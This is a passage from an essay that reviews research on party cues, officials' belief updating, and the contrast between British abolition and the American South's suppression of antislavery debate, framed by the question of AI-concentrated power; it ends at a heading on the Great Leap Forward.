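Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, makes the strongest case for party cues in wartime, though most of his evidence comes from wars other than Vietnam. Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime* quotes his conclusion from the Second World War and Iraq that there is "little evidence that citizens make complex cost/benefit calculations". People knew few basic facts about these wars, and support fell when politicians disagreed. Good Authority also quotes the political scientist Gary Jacobson, who found that Republicans who did not believe that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction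 supported the Iraq War more than Democrats who did believe it.

These explanations may describe different parts of one process. Casualties could make politicians break with a president, and their criticism could then move the public. If that is the main route, a rising death toll would change public opinion much less in a country where no politician dared to mention it. If people react directly to the losses, leaders could delay the reaction by all keeping quiet, but they would find it harder to prevent.

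### Testing cues against content

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effect of the person who delivers it. In one from 1994 that Zaller describes, James Kuklinski and Norman Hurley asked Black Americans about a statement that African Americans should rely more on themselves, keeping the words the same but varying the speaker. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 2.57 when the speaker was anonymous, 2.97 when it was George H. W. Bush, 3.87 when it was Clarence Thomas and 4.11 when it was Jesse Jackson.

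Berinsky ran a similar test on a hypothetical war. He asked 4,019 American adults about intervening to defend South Korea, and varied the parties' positions, the reasons given and the likely casualties. Support was between 12% and 22% higher when both parties favoured intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the reasons and casualty estimates moved support by between 5% and 12%. Respondents read only one to three sentences about the policy, so this wasn't a very demanding test of whether party positions outweigh information about the policy.

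In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave people more to read. He showed them news-style articles on health policy, and varied what the policy would do and which party supported it. Policy descriptions affected people's views at least as much as party cues did, and the cues did not stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock notes that people rarely see even modest descriptions of policies in ordinary life.

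Survey participants know that someone is studying them, and many of these cues were fictitious. David Broockman and Daniel Butler avoided both problems in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017). They persuaded state legislators to send constituents real letters with randomly assigned content. Some letters announced a position that the recipient was known to oppose, with either a full argument or hardly any. In a phone survey that seemed unrelated, constituents had often adopted the legislator's position, and they did not think less of legislators who had disagreed with them. Full arguments were little more persuasive than minimal ones, which is discouraging if we hope that elites spread good reasons along with their conclusions.

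Donald Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions, which let Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope separate loyalty to a party from belief in its ideas. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), they told some respondents that Trump supported the liberal side of an issue, told others that he supported the conservative side, and gave a third group no cue. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. The last group's response seems to conflict with that of Nixon's activists, but the survey gave people the cue directly, so even inattentive people received it. This skips the first step of Zaller's model.

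Followers can still be persuaded by arguments that contradict their leader's position. Ben Tappin, Berinsky and David Rand tested this in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023). They gave 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence drawn from a set of 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often had a larger effect than the argument, but the argument worked about as well with the cue as without it.

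People seem to have added the two together. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 7. Support would fall by 3 points, and a pollster would conclude that the argument had failed, but without the argument it would have fallen by 7. A correction can therefore be persuading people even while opinion moves the wrong way, and its effect may become visible once the leader stops contradicting it.

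### Same-sex marriage, where leading politicians followed

When Gallup asked in 1996 whether same-sex marriages should be legally valid, 27% of Americans said yes. That year Bill Clinton signed a law that denied such marriages federal recognition. By May 2011, 53% said yes. Much of the public therefore supported same-sex marriage before Barack Obama, who had opposed it in the 2008 election, endorsed it in May 2012 and Hillary Clinton did so in March 2013.

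Part of the change came from generational replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of adults were replaced over those 15 years, and 20% of those who died supported same-sex marriage compared with 60% of those who replaced them, overall support would rise by a quarter of 40 points, or 10 points. Gallup recorded a rise of 26 points. On these assumptions, most of the rise came from people changing their minds. Dawn Baunach reached a similar conclusion from survey data in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012).

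In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 28% of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had once held a different view, and about a third of these said they had changed because they knew someone who was gay. A friend or relative who comes out can thus correct people's beliefs without any politician's involvement. Events rarely expose a moral error, but the people harmed by the old view were in almost every family and town, so they could reach people who would never have listened to an activist.

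Elites also took part in the movement for gay rights. Lawyers brought cases, judges in Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2003, and television writers created sympathetic gay characters. Party cues mattered as well. In survey data from 2008 that Zaller presents, well-informed Democrats and Republicans were divided over civil unions for gay couples, just as they were over taxes and Iraq. Cues from leaders could still speed up changes in opinion. Before Obama endorsed same-sex marriage, Public Policy Polling found Black voters in Maryland opposed to their state's new marriage law by 56% to 39%. Shortly afterwards, they favoured it by 55% to 36%. Two polls in one state can't prove that Obama caused the change, but the timing would be a large coincidence if he didn't.

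### Zaller's second thoughts

Twenty years after the book, Zaller thought the core of the model still worked but he had overstated its importance. Elites shape what people tell pollsters, but many of the opinions that matter most in politics are of another kind, and some of these are very hard for elites to shape.

Zaller's main example was again Vietnam, but he now emphasised latent opinion, the political scientist V. O. Key's term for the views voters will hold at some later point, usually the next election, once a policy has had its effects and opponents have attacked it. In 1963 John F. Kennedy told a friendly journalist, "We don't have a prayer of staying in Vietnam," but added that he could not give up the territory to the Communists and still win re-election. Johnson also doubted that the war would succeed, and worried that Congress might impeach him if he lost Vietnam. Polls at the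 time suggested that most Americans did not want a war, but both presidents apparently believed that voters would punish them more for losing Vietnam than for fighting there.

The 2002 vote on Iraq was similar. Gallup found that 79% of Americans supported an invasion if other countries took part, but only 38% if the United States had to act alone. Even so, a party strategist told the *Washington Post* that every House Democrat in a tough race planned to back George W. Bush's resolution, which allowed unilateral action. These Democrats expected voters to punish a vote against it.

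This creates a problem for almost all the non-experimental evidence on cues. Politicians choose which cues to give and tend to avoid those they expect to fail. Kennedy never told Americans to accept a Communist victory, for example, so no survey could show whether they would have rejected that cue. Researchers therefore see few of the failures and overestimate how easily elites can lead. The legislators' letters are valuable partly because the researchers, not the legislators, decided which constituents would be sent a position they disliked.

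Zaller also doubts how deeply people hold the opinions they take from leaders. He cites Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012), which found that partisans adopted their candidate's positions but gave those positions little weight when they voted. Zaller now thinks the jump of 45 points in a few days in the Nixon example may have been due more to how weakly the activists held their old view than to Nixon's skill as a leader.

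On some issues, people change leaders instead of changing their opinions. Between 1982 and 1997, opinions on abortion were almost as stable as party loyalty, and as the parties moved apart on the issue, some well-informed people who cared about it switched parties. Activists had often forced the parties to take a position. In his 1992 book, Zaller portrayed new ideas as starting with scientifically minded experts and passing down through politicians. He has since abandoned that view and now sees interest groups and activists as more important. He calls the revised account a sketch and admits he has no strong evidence for it.

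Step 3 of the argument about concentrated power is that dependence on voters gives elites a reason to listen and so to correct their mistakes. Kennedy's calculation complicates that step. Two presidents who privately doubted the war fought it partly because they depended on voters. A ruler who didn't need votes would have been freer to leave Vietnam, but also freer to stay there after 1968.

### Cues carry errors as well as corrections

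Zaller's formula has no term for whether a message is true. Someone who accepts a claim because a trusted politician made it will accept a false claim for the same reason.

*Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild 2012) gives American examples of elites both correcting and misleading the public. The Surgeon General first reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964 and issued further reports almost every year for decades. Between 1960 and 1990, the share of the public that linked smoking to cancer rose from about half to nearly all. Cigarette consumption fell from a peak of 4,345 per adult in 1963 to just under 1,700 in 2006, though warning labels and advertising bans presumably contributed to the decline. In the early twentieth century, American elites had been about as successful in promoting eugenics and racial science, which most people in the dominant groups accepted.

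In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was known to be cautious about invading Iraq, presented the government's evidence on Iraqi weapons to the United Nations. Support for an invasion rose in several series of polls. Around the time of the invasion, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, despite a widely publicised report by the UN's inspector that it probably did not. By November more than half thought that President Bush had lied or hidden important information. Hochschild notes that elites were more clearly divided by then, so the public may have been responding to that division as well as to the failure to find weapons.

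When leaders agree on a mistake, the mainstream effect makes the people who follow the news most closely the most likely to believe it, as happened with Vietnam in 1964. The least attentive may be right only because they did not hear the leaders' message. When leaders disagree openly, attentive people hear an alternative from someone they already trust, and everyone else hears it as the dissent becomes more prominent. The two senators who dissented in 1964 were too few to have this effect.

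Disagreement among elites can also mislead the public. Climate scientists largely agreed about global warming throughout the 2000s, yet the share of Americans who told Gallup that its effects had already begun fell from 61% in 2008 to 49% in 2011. Hochschild suggests that people sometimes fail to follow a sound consensus because the elites they hear from are divided. Disagreement also does little to correct the beliefs of people who distrust the dissenters. According to Zaller, most Republicans kept supporting the Iraq War in 2003 and 2004, after the stated reason for it had proved false.

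A narrow group might argue fiercely in private and still present a united front. The private argument could be enough for the group to correct its own beliefs, if its members respond to evidence. But the public would see only the agreement, and could not tell whether the group had settled a question on good evidence or its members were afraid to reopen it. People would then have to rely on what they could learn for themselves. Many learned a great deal when a brother or a colleague came out as gay, but they could find out very little about whether Iraq had chemical weapons.

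## Experiments on whether officials change their minds

To correct a mistaken policy, officials have to come across the evidence, judge it sensibly and have a reason to act on it. When a government ignores good advice, historians often can't tell which of these was missing. Experimenters have a better chance, because they can give evidence to some officials and withhold it from others.

### Reminder letters in Brazil

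*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 1,818 newly elected Brazilian mayors at their national confederation's convention in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, picked at random, to a 45-minute session on the cheap policy of sending people letters to remind them to pay their taxes. A local instructor described trials in which such letters had raised payment, and each attendee took home a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came, giving up time for networking or other talks.

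Surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

Mayors who choose to attend a talk about tax may already be keener on collecting it, so the team compared all the mayors it had invited with all those it had not. Being invited raised adoption by only about four points. To estimate the effect of attending, the team in effect divided that gap by the gap in attendance. The resulting estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from roughly zero to 20 points.

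Officials in the tax departments gave almost the same answers as the mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were just saying what the researchers hoped to hear. They also guessed the letters' effect more accurately if their mayor had attended, so mayors seem to have passed the evidence on to their staff. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a bare recommendation, without any research behind it, would have worked as well.

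They conclude that lack of information was holding policy back. That seems right for some municipalities, but most of those that could have adopted a reminder policy did not. If the mayors who attended were like the uninvited group, about 68% of them did not already have such a policy, and a rise of 10.3 points means roughly one in seven of these adopted one. The policy was cheap, raised money and offended few people. The people presenting it also had standing, since the mayors' own confederation ran the session with researchers from Columbia and Harvard. A critic with no standing and an expensive proposal would presumably persuade fewer officials.

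### How officials weigh what they read

A separate experiment by the same team studied the judgement of 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. Working alone on tablets, the officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, and could then buy the result of a real trial. The four available trials came from Jamaica (a sample of 130), Michigan (123), Colombia (1,420) and the United States as a whole (4,667).

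Officials paid with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. Each had 100 tickets and named the most they would give up, and the researchers then drew a price at random. Anyone whose limit was at least that price paid only the price, so nobody gained by understating their interest. The average offer was 45 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% of officials offered something. The price was usually zero, so the team could also see how the less interested officials reacted.

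On average, their beliefs moved as if they were mixing the old belief with the new result:

$$\text{new belief} = (1-\pi)\times\text{old belief} + \pi\times\text{study result}$$

The weight on the study, $\pi$, was about one-third. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read that a trial had found 0.1 would end up at about 0.3. (An extra year of high school in Brazil goes with a gain of about 0.2.)

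Individual responses varied widely. About 28% of officials did not change their answers, 15% moved away from the result and 13% moved past it. Officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, so rounding explains some of these responses.

The officials gave larger trials more weight, but apparently not enough. If a trial's precision depends only on its sample size, the ratio $\pi/(1-\pi)$ should grow in proportion to sample size for someone who follows the rules of probability. The Colombian trial was 11 times as large as the Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. The national American trial was 38 times as large as the Michigan one, and the ratio was 5.4 times as high. Officials may have trusted the large trials too little or the small ones too much.

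Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people give good news more weight than bad and whether they pay too little attention to how uncertain a result is. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary school programme. They then saw invented results, including one that was either two percentage points better or two points worse than they expected.

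In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, participants gave good news more weight than bad news, by 0.17 on a scale where 1 means fully adopting the new result. When the researchers excluded everyone who had overshot the result or moved away from it, the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people neglect uncertainty was weaker still, and was significant in only one of three versions of the test. Officials in the Brazilian experiment gave good and bad news about equal weight. They may have been more careful because they were reading about real trials, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

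Even taken at face value, these errors are modest. In a simulation, a typical respondent who had read six studies would expect the programme to raise school enrolment by 4.5 points, when a correct calculation gives 4.1. The respondent would also be too confident, because their range of plausible effects would be about a third too narrow. When 308 respondents divided money between programmes, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice, they did take uncertainty into account. Those who saw imprecise results for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the budget.

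Policymakers expected more from the programmes than researchers did and were more confident in their expectations, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups handled new results, and they suggest that the groups disagreed because they had seen different evidence in the past. But the sample included only about 80 policymakers, so Vivalt and Coville could easily have missed such a difference.

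Officials may judge evidence much less fairly when the subject is more politically divisive than tax reminders or the size of a trial in Jamaica. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri ran experiments with staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid department, and found that ideology led these public servants to favour evidence for what they already believed.

### What politicians think voters want

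Elected politicians have a reason to care what their voters think, so a poll of their own district should be easy for them to act on. Butler and Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008 (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). Before a special session of the state legislature, they asked 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

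New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so the experiment was small. Alexander Coppock later reanalysed it to allow for legislators passing the polls on to like-minded colleagues, but his corrected estimates are too imprecise to show whether they did. He withdrew an earlier estimate, which put the total effect at nearly twice the original, in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017), because a coding error had produced it.

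The legislators who received no poll voted differently, so they had presumably misjudged their districts. Such mistakes are common. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) draws on 3,765 survey responses from American politicians in 2012 and 2014, most of them sitting state legislators or candidates for state office. It compares the politicians' guesses about local opinion with estimates from a large national survey of voters. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control. In districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one.

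Wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats made the same mistake, though a smaller one. Broockman and Skovron point to the people politicians hear from. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative in the US House, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. A survey can't prove that this contact caused the error. *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* considers both unequal contact and a second possible cause, politicians' own biases. Later research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* gives more support to the second. It found that elites tend to assume the public agrees with them, and found less evidence that they generally overestimate how conservative the public is.

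These results complicate the idea that the powerful listen to people they need. State legislators depend on votes about as directly as anyone can, yet many did not know what their voters wanted. If contact with constituents caused these mistakes, legislators were listening, but to the people who came to meetings and wrote letters. Learning what voters want also doesn't make a policy wiser, as Kennedy's and Johnson's choices on Vietnam suggest.

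### Who gets a meeting

Politicians also choose whom to hear. In an experiment Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the organisation told this only to randomly chosen offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

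This is fairly direct evidence that officials give more of their time to people they need. It is less encouraging about whether they correct their beliefs, because being a donor is not evidence that someone is right. The experiment measured only access, so it does not show that the donors changed anyone's mind.

Someone who can't get a meeting with a politician may still reach them through an aide or a colleague. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues and group deliberation affect legislators' positions. But politicians choose their own staff, and if a ruler picks aides for their loyalty, those aides may never pass on what outsiders tell them.

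### Mayors who could not run again

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so about 16% of the mayors at the convention (roughly 290) could not run in the next election. If mayors learn mainly because voters might punish them, these mayors should have been less interested in research. They were just as likely as other mayors to attend the session, and their municipalities seemed about as likely to adopt the letters. In the tablet experiment, mayors who could not run again did not offer less for research or give it less weight, and neither did mayors who had won by wide margins.

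Of these results, this one comes closest to testing step 3, and it is weak evidence against that step. At most about 60 final-term mayors could have attended the session, too few to detect anything but a large difference. These mayors also still depended on other people. Many could hope to run again later, they had to negotiate their budgets with city councillors, and most of their municipalities' money came from state and federal governments.

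The letters also helped mayors raise money, which they already wanted to do. A dictator also wants taxes paid, and might welcome evidence that a letter works. So an insulated elite could keep learning about technical matters, and might learn faster if AI systems showed it research it hadn't seen. A harder test would show leaders good evidence that a policy they had staked their reputations on was failing, and check whether those without rivals took it less seriously. None of these experiments did that, and officials in a real dictatorship would probably not agree to take part.

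Also, no one in these experiments tried to persuade an official that a policy was unjust. The Republicans who misjudged their districts' views on same-sex marriage were wrong about a fact, which a poll could have corrected. The poll would have given those who wanted re-election a reason to change their vote, but it could not have shown whether gay couples had a right to marry. A ruler who faced no election could have believed the same poll and left the law unchanged.

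## Slavery debated in Britain and silenced in the American South

Historians can examine whether an elite will give up a profitable practice once critics have argued that it is unjust, which no field experiment could test. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried more than half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805 Britain's Caribbean colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Yet Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in those colonies. Politicians in the American South faced much the same moral argument. From the mid-1830s they tried to keep it out of the mail, Congress and the universities, and slavery there ended only with the Civil War.

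Most British politicians owned no slaves, while many Southern ones did. Self-interest could therefore explain why Britain corrected its error and the South didn't, just as well as Britain's willingness to let critics speak.

### How outsiders reached Parliament

The first organised opponents of the slave trade were Quakers, a small Protestant group who could not sit in Parliament because their beliefs forbade them to swear the oath required of MPs. They petitioned against the trade in 1783 without success. A lasting movement began only in the late 1780s. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, attributes this to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Nine of the twelve founders of the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade were Quakers. Thomas Clarkson, who was not a Quaker, toured the country gathering evidence for them, and William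 Wilberforce, an evangelical MP, spoke for them in the House of Commons.

The society built a network of correspondents, many of them Quakers, who handed out pamphlets and later organised petitions. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, reports that the Commons received about 200 petitions in 1788. More than half called for abolition of the trade, and these came from 93 towns, boroughs and counties. Manchester's had 11,000 signatures, equal to a fifth of the town's population, according to Figueroa and Fouka (2023) in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*. Most of the movement's middle-class supporters could not vote.

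The government ordered an inquiry by the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers, and the Commons later held its own hearings. Local supporters found much of the evidence. William Rathbone, a Liverpool shipbuilder, obtained ships' crew lists. The Bristol committee introduced Clarkson to Alexander Falconbridge, a former slave-ship surgeon, who testified. Abolitionists in Plymouth printed a plan of a crammed slave ship, and the London committee redrew it using the measurements of a real one, the Brookes, and sent it to members of both Houses. Hercules Ross, a slave owner with an estate in Jamaica, also gave evidence to the Commons and publicly supported an end to the trade, according to the National Library of Scotland.

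The hearings also gave the trade's defenders a way to delay. In one month of spring 1789 they sent the Commons 32 petitions, against one from the abolitionists. They then insisted that the Privy Council's report was not enough and that MPs must hear evidence for themselves. Wilberforce's motion did not come to a vote until April 1791, when it lost by 163 to 88.

The organisers prepared the next campaign in secret. They asked trusted friends to hand out a summary of the evidence without mentioning petitions, so that planters would have no time to organise against them. The secrecy worked, and in 1792 the Commons received 519 petitions for abolition and none from the planters' side. The historian Seymour Drescher estimated that as many as 390,000 people had signed, but he had figures for only 44 petitions. Jones thinks the estimate is a little high, because newspapers tended to report the totals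 for large towns. More than 13,000 people signed in Glasgow, but only 464 signed the petition from the whole county of Shropshire.

The Commons now agreed to end the slave trade gradually, and set a date of 1796. The House of Lords opened another inquiry, but by August 1793 had heard only five days of evidence. By then Britain was at war with revolutionary France, mass petitioning looked like sedition, and the campaign collapsed. So even a fairly open Parliament, with good evidence and a large public campaign for abolition, took almost two decades from the first petitions to abolish the trade.

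Opinion among MPs did shift in that time. Figueroa and Fouka found that, among MPs who took a position in debate, 23 of 44 supported abolition in 1792 and 33 of 50 did in 1806–07. The two groups were not identical, so some of the rise may come from new members.

Emancipation took another quarter of a century and much larger campaigns. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the politician Henry Brougham presented 355 petitions together on one day in November 1830. By 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 had signed a petition against slavery. The act of that year paid slave owners £20 million, about 5% of Britain's GDP, but the people they had enslaved received no compensation. Those people became apprentices who had to keep working for their former owners until they gained full freedom in 1838.

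### Did abolition cost Britain anything?

Parliament's decision would be weak evidence that moral argument changed policy if slavery had already stopped being profitable, as Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). In his account, profits from the slave trade helped fund Britain's early industry, but the Caribbean colonies mattered less as industry grew. Their protected sugar market became a burden, and the planters lost their allies.

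Drescher (1977) replied in *Econocide* that Britain had abolished the slave trade when slavery was near its peak value, because the public forced it to. As The New York Review of Books summarises his figures, trade with the British West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. Its share of Britain's overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s and did not begin a long decline until well after 1807.

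Those figures make it hard to believe that Parliament was abandoning a business already in decline. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's efforts against slavery cost it about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, counting naval patrols, lost trade and more expensive sugar. However, taxpayers and sugar buyers bore much of that cost, so most of the people who voted on the policy may have paid little themselves.

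In Figueroa and Fouka's data on the Parliament that passed the 1833 act, only 51 of 550 MPs owned slaves or had other direct links to Caribbean plantations. They counted an MP as antislavery if he voted at least once for a shorter apprenticeship and minimal compensation, and about 38% did. Slave owners were 21 percentage points less likely than other MPs to do so, and industrialists 27 points more likely, after allowing for party, religion, education and the character of the constituency. Only one industrialist had links to slavery.

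Economic interest does not fully explain MPs' views on abolition. Aristocratic MPs had fewer ties to slavery than merchants but seem to have been less sympathetic to abolition, although the estimate is imprecise. Industrialists talked more than other MPs about fairness and harm, even in debates that had nothing to do with slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industrialisation gave more power to people who had little to lose from abolition and already held values that favoured it. On this account, elite opinion in Britain shifted partly because new people joined the elite.

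Their results fit poorly with the idea that elites listen because they need people's votes. Local support for abolition did not make an MP more likely to vote for it, although labour unrest was associated with more antislavery votes. MPs may have worried more about disorder than about losing their seats.

### How the South closed the debate

In August 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt of enslaved people in Southampton County, Virginia. White people killed more than 120 Black people in response. But as Bunk's *The Birthplace of American Slavery Debated Abolishing it* recounts, hundreds of white Virginians then petitioned the legislature to end slavery, and Richmond's newspapers argued for abolition. At the time Virginia had more enslaved people than any other state.

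William Goode, a proslavery delegate, thought that merely discussing emancipation would encourage more revolts. The Nat Turner Project's *The Debate* explains that he tried to stop a committee from considering emancipation, but instead brought the subject before the whole assembly. Thomas Jefferson's grandson proposed freeing enslaved people's future children. After weeks of argument, much of it about property rights, the delegates voted 65 to 58 for a compromise that expressed a wish for slavery to end eventually but declared that the time had not come to legislate. The assembly then tightened controls on enslaved people and looked for ways to remove free Black people from the state.

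British planters had used Goode's argument too. After enslaved people in the French colony of St Domingue (now Haiti) revolted in 1791, the planters' side blamed abolitionists and warned that Britain's colonies were in danger. Clarkson published a reply arguing that only abolition could prevent more revolts. In the South, fear of revolt became a reason to stop such replies from circulating. British MPs could be calmer because they lived an ocean away from the plantations.

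In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society posted pamphlets to ministers, businessmen and public figures across the South. On the night of 29 July, men broke into the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, and took the sacks of pamphlets. In a radio programme archived by Bunk, the historian Richard John says they burned the pamphlets the next evening in front of a crowd of 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population. A committee that included a former governor then began searching steamships for more pamphlets.

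Charleston's postmaster asked the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, what to do. According to Time, Kendall told him to use his own judgment, because officials owed an obligation to the law but "a higher one to the communities in which we live". Gillman, Graber and Whittington point out in *The Post-Office Controversy* that no law allowed postmasters to hold back the pamphlets. Kendall and President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to pass one.

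Congress was receiving as many as 130,000 antislavery petitions in a single year. In May 1836 the House of Representatives voted 117 to 68 for a "gag rule", under which it set aside every petition about slavery without reading, printing or discussing it. In 1840 it refused to accept them at all. British petitioners had lost their first vote, but only after three years of hearings.

Churches had given Northern and Southern ministers another place to argue about slavery. Methodists split in 1844 and 1845, after Northern delegates objected to a Georgia bishop who owned slaves. Baptists split in 1845, after a mission board refused to appoint slaveholders as missionaries. In both cases Southerners walked out in response to Northern pressure, which might have changed minds but instead ended the debate within the church.

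By the 1850s, a Southerner could lose his job for even mild dissent over slavery. In August 1856 someone asked Benjamin Hedrick, a chemistry professor at the University of North Carolina, whether he would vote for John C. Frémont, the presidential candidate of the antislavery Republican Party. According to NCpedia, Hedrick said he would if he could, and a Raleigh newspaper began a campaign against him. His published defence was hardly radical. It argued in part, as quoted in NC State University's *Professor Hedrick's Defence*, that keeping slavery out of the West would stop owners from taking away slaves "who may be more profitably employed at home".

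The faculty condemned Hedrick by 12 votes to 1. The one dissenter objected only that nobody suspected the faculty of Republican sympathies, according to a newspaper report reproduced by House Divided. The university dismissed him a week after his defence appeared, and he fled north after a mob tried to tar and feather him.

Hinton Helper, another North Carolinian, argued in *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857) that slavery had left the region poorer than the North. He was a white supremacist who cared far more about poor white people than about enslaved ones, so his book appealed largely to white readers' own interests. States across the South banned it and arrested people who owned copies. Daniel Worth, a Methodist minister whose North Carolina churches had gained 130 members in about two years, received a one-year prison sentence for distributing it.

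### Self-interest or silence?

Perhaps slaveholders had heard the arguments for abolition, rejected them because slavery made them rich, and then silenced critics to protect it. If so, censorship resulted from their beliefs and did little to cause them.

Virginia's example supports this view. Its legislators openly debated emancipation three years before the bonfire in Charleston, and still kept slavery. The debate also seems to have hardened opinion on the proslavery side, whose speakers began to defend slavery more fully and zealously than before.

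The best quantitative evidence on self-interest comes from Masera and Rosenberg (2020), in *Tell Me What You Grow, and I'll Tell You What You Think*. As settlers moved west they opened up better cotton land, which made slavery less profitable in older counties whose own soil had not changed. Masera and Rosenberg measured this with a county's "land rank":

$$\text{Land-Rank}_{it} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_t} w_j \, I(RP_j \ge RP_i)$$

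Here $RP_i$ is how well county $i$ suits cotton compared with wheat, $w_j$ is the area of county $j$, and $N_t$ is the number of settled Southern counties in year $t$. $I$ equals 1 if county $j$ suits cotton at least as well as county $i$, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the area of settled land that could compete with county $i$ in growing cotton, so a higher sum is worse for slave owners in county $i$.

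In the median county this area grew by about a million square kilometres between 1810 and 1860. A change of that size lowered both the enslaved share of the population and political support for slavery, which Masera and Rosenberg measured through elections and votes in Congress, by 11 to 15 percentage points. By an estimate based on data from the 1830s, slave owners moving away explains at most about 30% of the political change, so many of the people who stayed must have changed how they voted.

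Masera and Rosenberg also counted words about slavery in 90,000 issues of 282 newspapers. For the same rise in land rank, proslavery papers used about 60% fewer such words per issue, while papers tied to other parties used more than four times as many. Word counts can't show what the papers said about slavery, but opposition papers evidently discussed it more freely where it paid less, so economic interest was part of the reason for the silence.

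That strongly supports the objection, at least for slave owners. The behaviour of British slave owners also supports it. They had many chances to hear the case against them, in newspapers, at hearings and from other MPs, and a few, like Ross, accepted part of it. Most slave owners in Parliament did not vote with the abolitionists in 1833. Argument seems to have changed few owners' minds, as with the American slaveholders Anderson studied. Parliament ended colonial slavery by outvoting the owners and compensating them.

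Silence probably mattered more for everyone else. About 70% of white families in North Carolina owned no slaves, according to ANCHOR, a state history site. They had enough votes to threaten the planters, and Helper was writing for people like them. British abolitionists had persuaded a similar audience of people who owned no slaves that nobody should. Southern officials kept white Southerners without slaves from hearing the case by jailing Worth and banning Helper's book.

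Open debate might not have won over white Southerners who owned no slaves. Some hoped to own slaves one day, and many valued a system that ranked them above Black people whatever their income. About a third of the South's population was enslaved, so emancipation would have changed daily life there in a way it did not in Manchester. Britain and the South differ too much for us to separate the effect of suppressing debate from the effect of self-interest. For that, we would need two societies with equally large stakes in slavery, only one of which allowed debate.

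### Rivals the planters could not silence

Slavery could be unjust and still make money, so events alone were unlikely to expose the error. Enslaved people could not vote, and Southern law gave them almost no way to make their case. Virginia's legislators debated emancipation only after some enslaved people had rebelled. Correcting the error therefore depended on other people who had less at stake and enough power to act.

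Southern leaders' control over what people read did not extend to the North. The gag rule passed with the help of Northern Democrats, who thought the antislavery petitions threatened the Union. John Quincy Adams, a former president who represented Massachusetts in the House, attacked the rule year after year. He argued that citizens had a right to petition regardless of one's view of slavery, which gave colleagues who were not abolitionists a reason to join him. In 1842 his opponents tried to censure him, but the House set their motion aside by 106 votes to 93. According to the National Archives, more Northern members took his side as antislavery feeling grew in the North. The House repealed the rule in 1844 by 108 votes to 80. Republicans later used Helper's book as a campaign document in the North, while people in the South were going to jail for owning it.

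If AI concentrated power in a narrow group whose wealth or authority depended on a moral mistake, the group might not give up that mistake even after hearing every objection. Keeping its members in touch with critics would therefore not be enough. It would matter more whether anyone outside the group could still overrule it.

Rivals and open debate do not make correction likely, either. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's summary of an interview with Brown, people in many slaveholding civilisations questioned slavery, but no lasting, successful moral campaign against it appeared until the British one. Brown thinks this is mainly because slavery was so useful to the powerful. He takes the rarity of such campaigns as a sign that abolition was not inevitable, even in Britain.

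## False reports in China's Great Leap Forward

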